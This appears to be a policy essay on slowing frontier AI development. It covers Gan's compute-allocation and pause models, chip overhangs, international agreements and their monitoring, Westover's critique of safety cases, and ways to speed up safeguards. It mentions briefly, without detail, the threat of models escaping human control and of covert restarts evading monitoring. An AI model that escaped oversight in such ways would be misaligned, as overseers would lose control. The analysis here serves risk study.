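AI may do most alignment research, but it will still need time to do it. Carlsmith, who works at Anthropic but writes only for himself, argues that people should at least be "building the brakes", or making restraint possible before they know whether they will need it. He says that anyone who accepts that survival might require a major slowdown, yet opposes having the option, is in effect planning to die in that case. This is a strong argument for having brakes, but it doesn't settle when to use them or whether they would work. Carlsmith also worries that international restraint could concentrate power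 or give ground to authoritarian governments.

### Who gives up the computing power?

Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, models a laboratory that divides its computing power among capability research, safety research and customers. The danger at each moment is

hazard = (h + k × rate of progress) × e^(−S),

where h is the danger per month of having a model with the current level of ability, k is the danger per unit of ability gained, and S is the stock of safety knowledge. If the hazard over the whole period adds up to H, the probability of catastrophe is 1 − e^(−H).

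The period runs from AI that automates the engineering side of AI research to AI that outperforms top experts in every field. At full speed it lasts 18 months and has a 75 percent chance of ending in catastrophe, which corresponds to an H of about 1.39. Gan takes the 18 months and the 75 percent from an example by the AI Futures Project and says they describe a scenario, not an estimate. The laboratory starts by using 50 percent of its computing power for capability research, 5 percent for safety research and 45 percent for serving customers.

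If the share for safety is s percent, safety knowledge grows at

½ + ½√(s/5)

times its original rate. Moving about 10 percentage points from customers to safety raises s to 14.8, which makes knowledge grow 1.36 times as fast. If the laboratory does more of this work early, the knowledge protects it for longer, and the probability of catastrophe falls from 75 to 51 percent. Starting from 25 percent, it falls to 14. In both cases H falls by nearly half.

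The fall from 75 to 51 percent involves no slowdown, because capability research keeps its half of the computing power and every new model arrives on its original date. The best policy Gan tested that also slowed capability research did less than one percentage point better for the same loss to customers. In this scenario, most of the benefit comes from putting more resources into safety, which a company could do without waiting for its rivals to slow down.

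Taking computing power from capability research also gives safety researchers more time before each new model arrives. Near the policy that gives safety 14.8 percent, each unit taken from capability research reduces hazard 25 percent more than a unit taken from customers. But customers then wait longer for better models, and for the computing power that capability research will release when it ends. If at least 63.5 percent of computing power can serve customers after that research ends, it is better to take the extra computing power from customers. Otherwise capability research should contribute too. The answer also depends on how much a company already spends on research. According to Anthropic's accounts, at least 73 percent of its computing costs go to uses other than serving paying customers, and on those figures capability research would be the better source.

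These results depend on how much safety research reduces the risk. Again following the AI Futures Project, Gan chose a value for this effect that makes a 12-month pause at the start cut the risk from 75 to 40 percent, so the model can't be evidence that a pause would work. If a year of research reduced the logarithm of the hazard by half as much, the same pause would leave a risk of about 56 percent, ignoring any danger during the pause itself. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) acknowledges that nobody has measured this effect. The allocation model also assumes that safety knowledge stays useful for stronger models, that regulators can see how companies use their computing power, and that the danger ends when the period does.

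### When waiting is itself dangerous

In the hazard formula, h measures the danger from each month of exposure, such as criminals misusing existing models, and k measures the danger from each step to a more capable system. If the same steps take twice as long, people spend twice as many months exposed to the first danger, while the second doesn't change. A slowdown therefore reduces total risk only if people learn enough in the extra time to make up for the longer exposure.

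The economists Leopold Aschenbrenner and Philip Trammell build a growth model around this distinction. As Gan summarises it, faster technological development can lower total risk when staying at the current level of technology is itself risky. Their model has only one kind of technology, so it addresses how fast to advance, while Gan's addresses how to divide effort between safety and capability.

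Suppose the world faces a 1 percent chance of catastrophe each year until it completes a transition to safe advanced AI, and the transition itself carries a 20 percent risk of catastrophe. If the transition takes five years, the chance of avoiding catastrophe is 0.99^5 × 0.8, or about 76 percent. If it takes ten years and is just as risky, the chance falls to 72 percent. The extra five years are worthwhile only if they reduce the transition risk from 20 percent to below about 16 percent. If the yearly risk were 0.1 percent, reducing the transition risk to just below 19.6 percent would be enough.

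People who fear engineered pandemics or nuclear war during a slowdown have a reason to want AI sooner, as long as AI would reduce those dangers. But if the main danger comes from AI itself, a pause at a fairly safe level of ability adds little yearly risk. That risk may even fall as people fix software and build defences against existing models.

### Would stockpiled chips undo a pause?

A pause in research doesn't stop chip factories, so companies could resume with far more computing power and make rapid progress. Carlsmith calls this unused potential an "overhang". In Gan's scenario, computing power doubles every six months, and quadrupling it doubles the speed of research. Without a pause, the laboratory would finish in 18 months. After a year's pause, it would finish about 11 months after restarting, so the pause would delay the final system by only about five months.

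A limit that continues after the pause would prevent the jump. Gan shows that a laboratory starting a year late could follow the original schedule with an eighth of its computing power instead of half. It could use the rest to serve customers or do safety research. In an extreme version, the laboratory first uses all its computing power for safety research, then follows the original schedule and gives safety research whatever computing power that leaves. This results in an 8 percent risk of catastrophe, compared with 75 percent at full speed, but customers get nothing for the first two years. The growing stock of chips can therefore make a slowdown safer, if regulators can stop companies from using all of it for capability research.

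Stockpiled ideas are harder to control than stockpiled chips. Carlsmith points out that chips come from a very specific supply chain, which makes them easier for governments to monitor than research into better training methods. If that research continues during a pause, a hidden group of chips can train more capable models each year even if nobody adds to it.

### What if a rival keeps going?

*AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (Axios, 2026) reports that many AI company leaders see a possible need to slow down, but that any company doing so alone would fall behind. Countries have the same problem. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) describes a rival country that starts six months behind the leading country and gets 81 percent of its initial progress from the leader's ideas. If the leader stops, the rival has less and less to copy, so it needs 12 months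 to catch up instead of six.

That protection weakens as the rival's computing power grows. After the two countries have paused for 24 months, the rival could secretly restart and catch up in 5.7 months. Gan calculates that an agreement stays worthwhile for both countries only while catching up takes at least 6.9 months, because with less time they would have to spend more on monitoring than they gain from the agreement. The pause reaches that limit after 18.9 months. Halving the cost of monitoring extends the agreement to 31.8 months, while doubling it makes an agreement impossible from the start. These numbers all come from an illustrative scenario. The AI Futures Project's own plan includes a five-year pause, which would need better terms than the ones in this scenario.

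A slowdown in one country could even raise the global risk. In the same model, if the rival keeps racing, requiring the leading country to do research with older AI models lowers that country's own chance of causing a catastrophe but raises the global chance of one. The rule slows the leader most near the end of the race, when the rival can catch up at a high level of capability. Amodei's waiting period is a short version of such a rule, so it could have the same drawback.

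Amodei replies, as summarized in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026), that the United States has other ways to hold China back and enough of a lead to take reasonable precautions. Lifland agrees that there is a lead but thinks very low risk requires many years of slowdown, far longer than the lead. Lifland would pause AI research as soon as possible, partly to show China that the United States is serious, then try to negotiate and, if talks failed, resume as slowly as possible without losing the lead. Much of the disagreement is about how long alignment will take. If a year is enough, one country might manage it alone, but if it takes ten, even Gan's longest agreement is too short.

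Some critics doubt that the companies mean what they say. Outlook Business reports that the AI researcher Gary Marcus saw Anthropic's June proposal as a rhetorical move ahead of the company's stock market listing. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, questions whether the industry should regulate itself at all. The proposals for outside evaluators and binding laws partly answer these doubts, since they wouldn't depend on a company's good intentions.

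### Could a slowdown become an empty exercise?

Companies might slow down and learn little about safety. One of the AI Futures Project's options is a pause in which all computing power serves customers. This would give society time but leave safety researchers no computing power for experiments. Regulators can instead require that a minimum share of computing power go to safety research, or keep a limit in place until developers meet a safety standard. With a safety standard, companies can't just wait for the limit to expire, but somebody has to judge whether they have met the standard.

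One way to judge this is with a safety case, in which a company argues that its model won't cause harm or escape human control. If outside auditors find the argument unconvincing, the company has to stop until it fixes the problem. Westover (2026), in *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now*, expects this process to become a formality. Nobody yet knows, even in theory, how to show convincingly that a model capable of serious harm is safe. Auditors would therefore have to rely on loose judgement while under great pressure to let development continue, and companies might carry on as before with the auditors' approval.

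Westover also thinks safety cases would come too late. If companies wait until the danger is close to slow down, the measures for slowing down may work less well than expected. And if auditors only block companies from deploying dangerous models, someone could still steal the models or the methods for building them. As a stopgap, Westover would ban companies from using models less than six months old for AI research, or limit how much computing power they use for that research. An inspector could check whether companies follow these rules without deciding how dangerous a model is.

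The simpler rules also have a drawback. They control how computing power is used but leave the level of danger uncertain, so they may be too strict for a safe model and too weak for a dangerous one. A direct limit on danger avoids this problem but makes the necessary delay hard to predict. In Gan's scenario, a final system built without any safety knowledge would be 57 times as dangerous as a limit close to 1 percent a month allows. A laboratory that did only safety research would need about 17 months to close that gap, or about 34 if the research were half as productive. Lifland, Westover's colleague, still wants governments to be able to block models, because contested government judgements seem better than leaving the decision to the companies.

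### Speeding up the slow side

Bostrom's differential technological development involves slowing dangerous technologies and speeding up safeguards. Speeding up safeguards has a practical advantage over a pause because a country or company can do it without its rivals' agreement and without falling behind.

The best evidence that slowing AI development can let slower processes catch up comes from software. In the first weeks of Project Glasswing, Anthropic's early-access programme for defenders, Claude Mythos Preview found more than ten thousand serious flaws in important software. Anthropic says the bottleneck in cyber defence has already moved from finding flaws to fixing them, so many of these flaws may have gone unfixed for a long time.

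Repairs can also speed up when one organisation controls both the software and the machines that run it. In April 2026 Claude made more than 800 fixes to Anthropic's own systems, which reduced one kind of error a thousandfold. The engineer in charge guessed that a person would have needed four years. The PHP project couldn't have matched that speed with AI alone, because thousands of other organisations had to install its fix. Anthropic also found that an AI review of every code change would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on its Claude website.

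Amodei suggests changes that would shorten some of the slowest steps in medicine. Regulators could accept a comparison group built from existing data, so a trial needs fewer volunteers. They could also accept an early sign that a treatment works, such as a change in the blood, instead of waiting years for the disease to develop. Both are still proposals, and the second saves time only if the early sign reliably predicts the later result.

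AI might help governments check that the other side is keeping its promises, as well as help them negotiate. In Gan's example, halving the cost of monitoring adds almost 13 months to an agreement, so cheaper inspections could be worth more than a short pause. Better forecasts would improve risk evaluation and let slow processes start earlier. A forecast that persuades people to start work on a safeguard a year sooner gains as much time as a one-year delay to AI.

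The evidence that tools can speed up government is weaker than the evidence that they can speed up software defence. The US Transportation Department's plan to draft rules with Gemini, for example, came with no measurement of how much sooner a sound rule would take effect. Even with faster drafts and better forecasts, governments can still disagree or do nothing.
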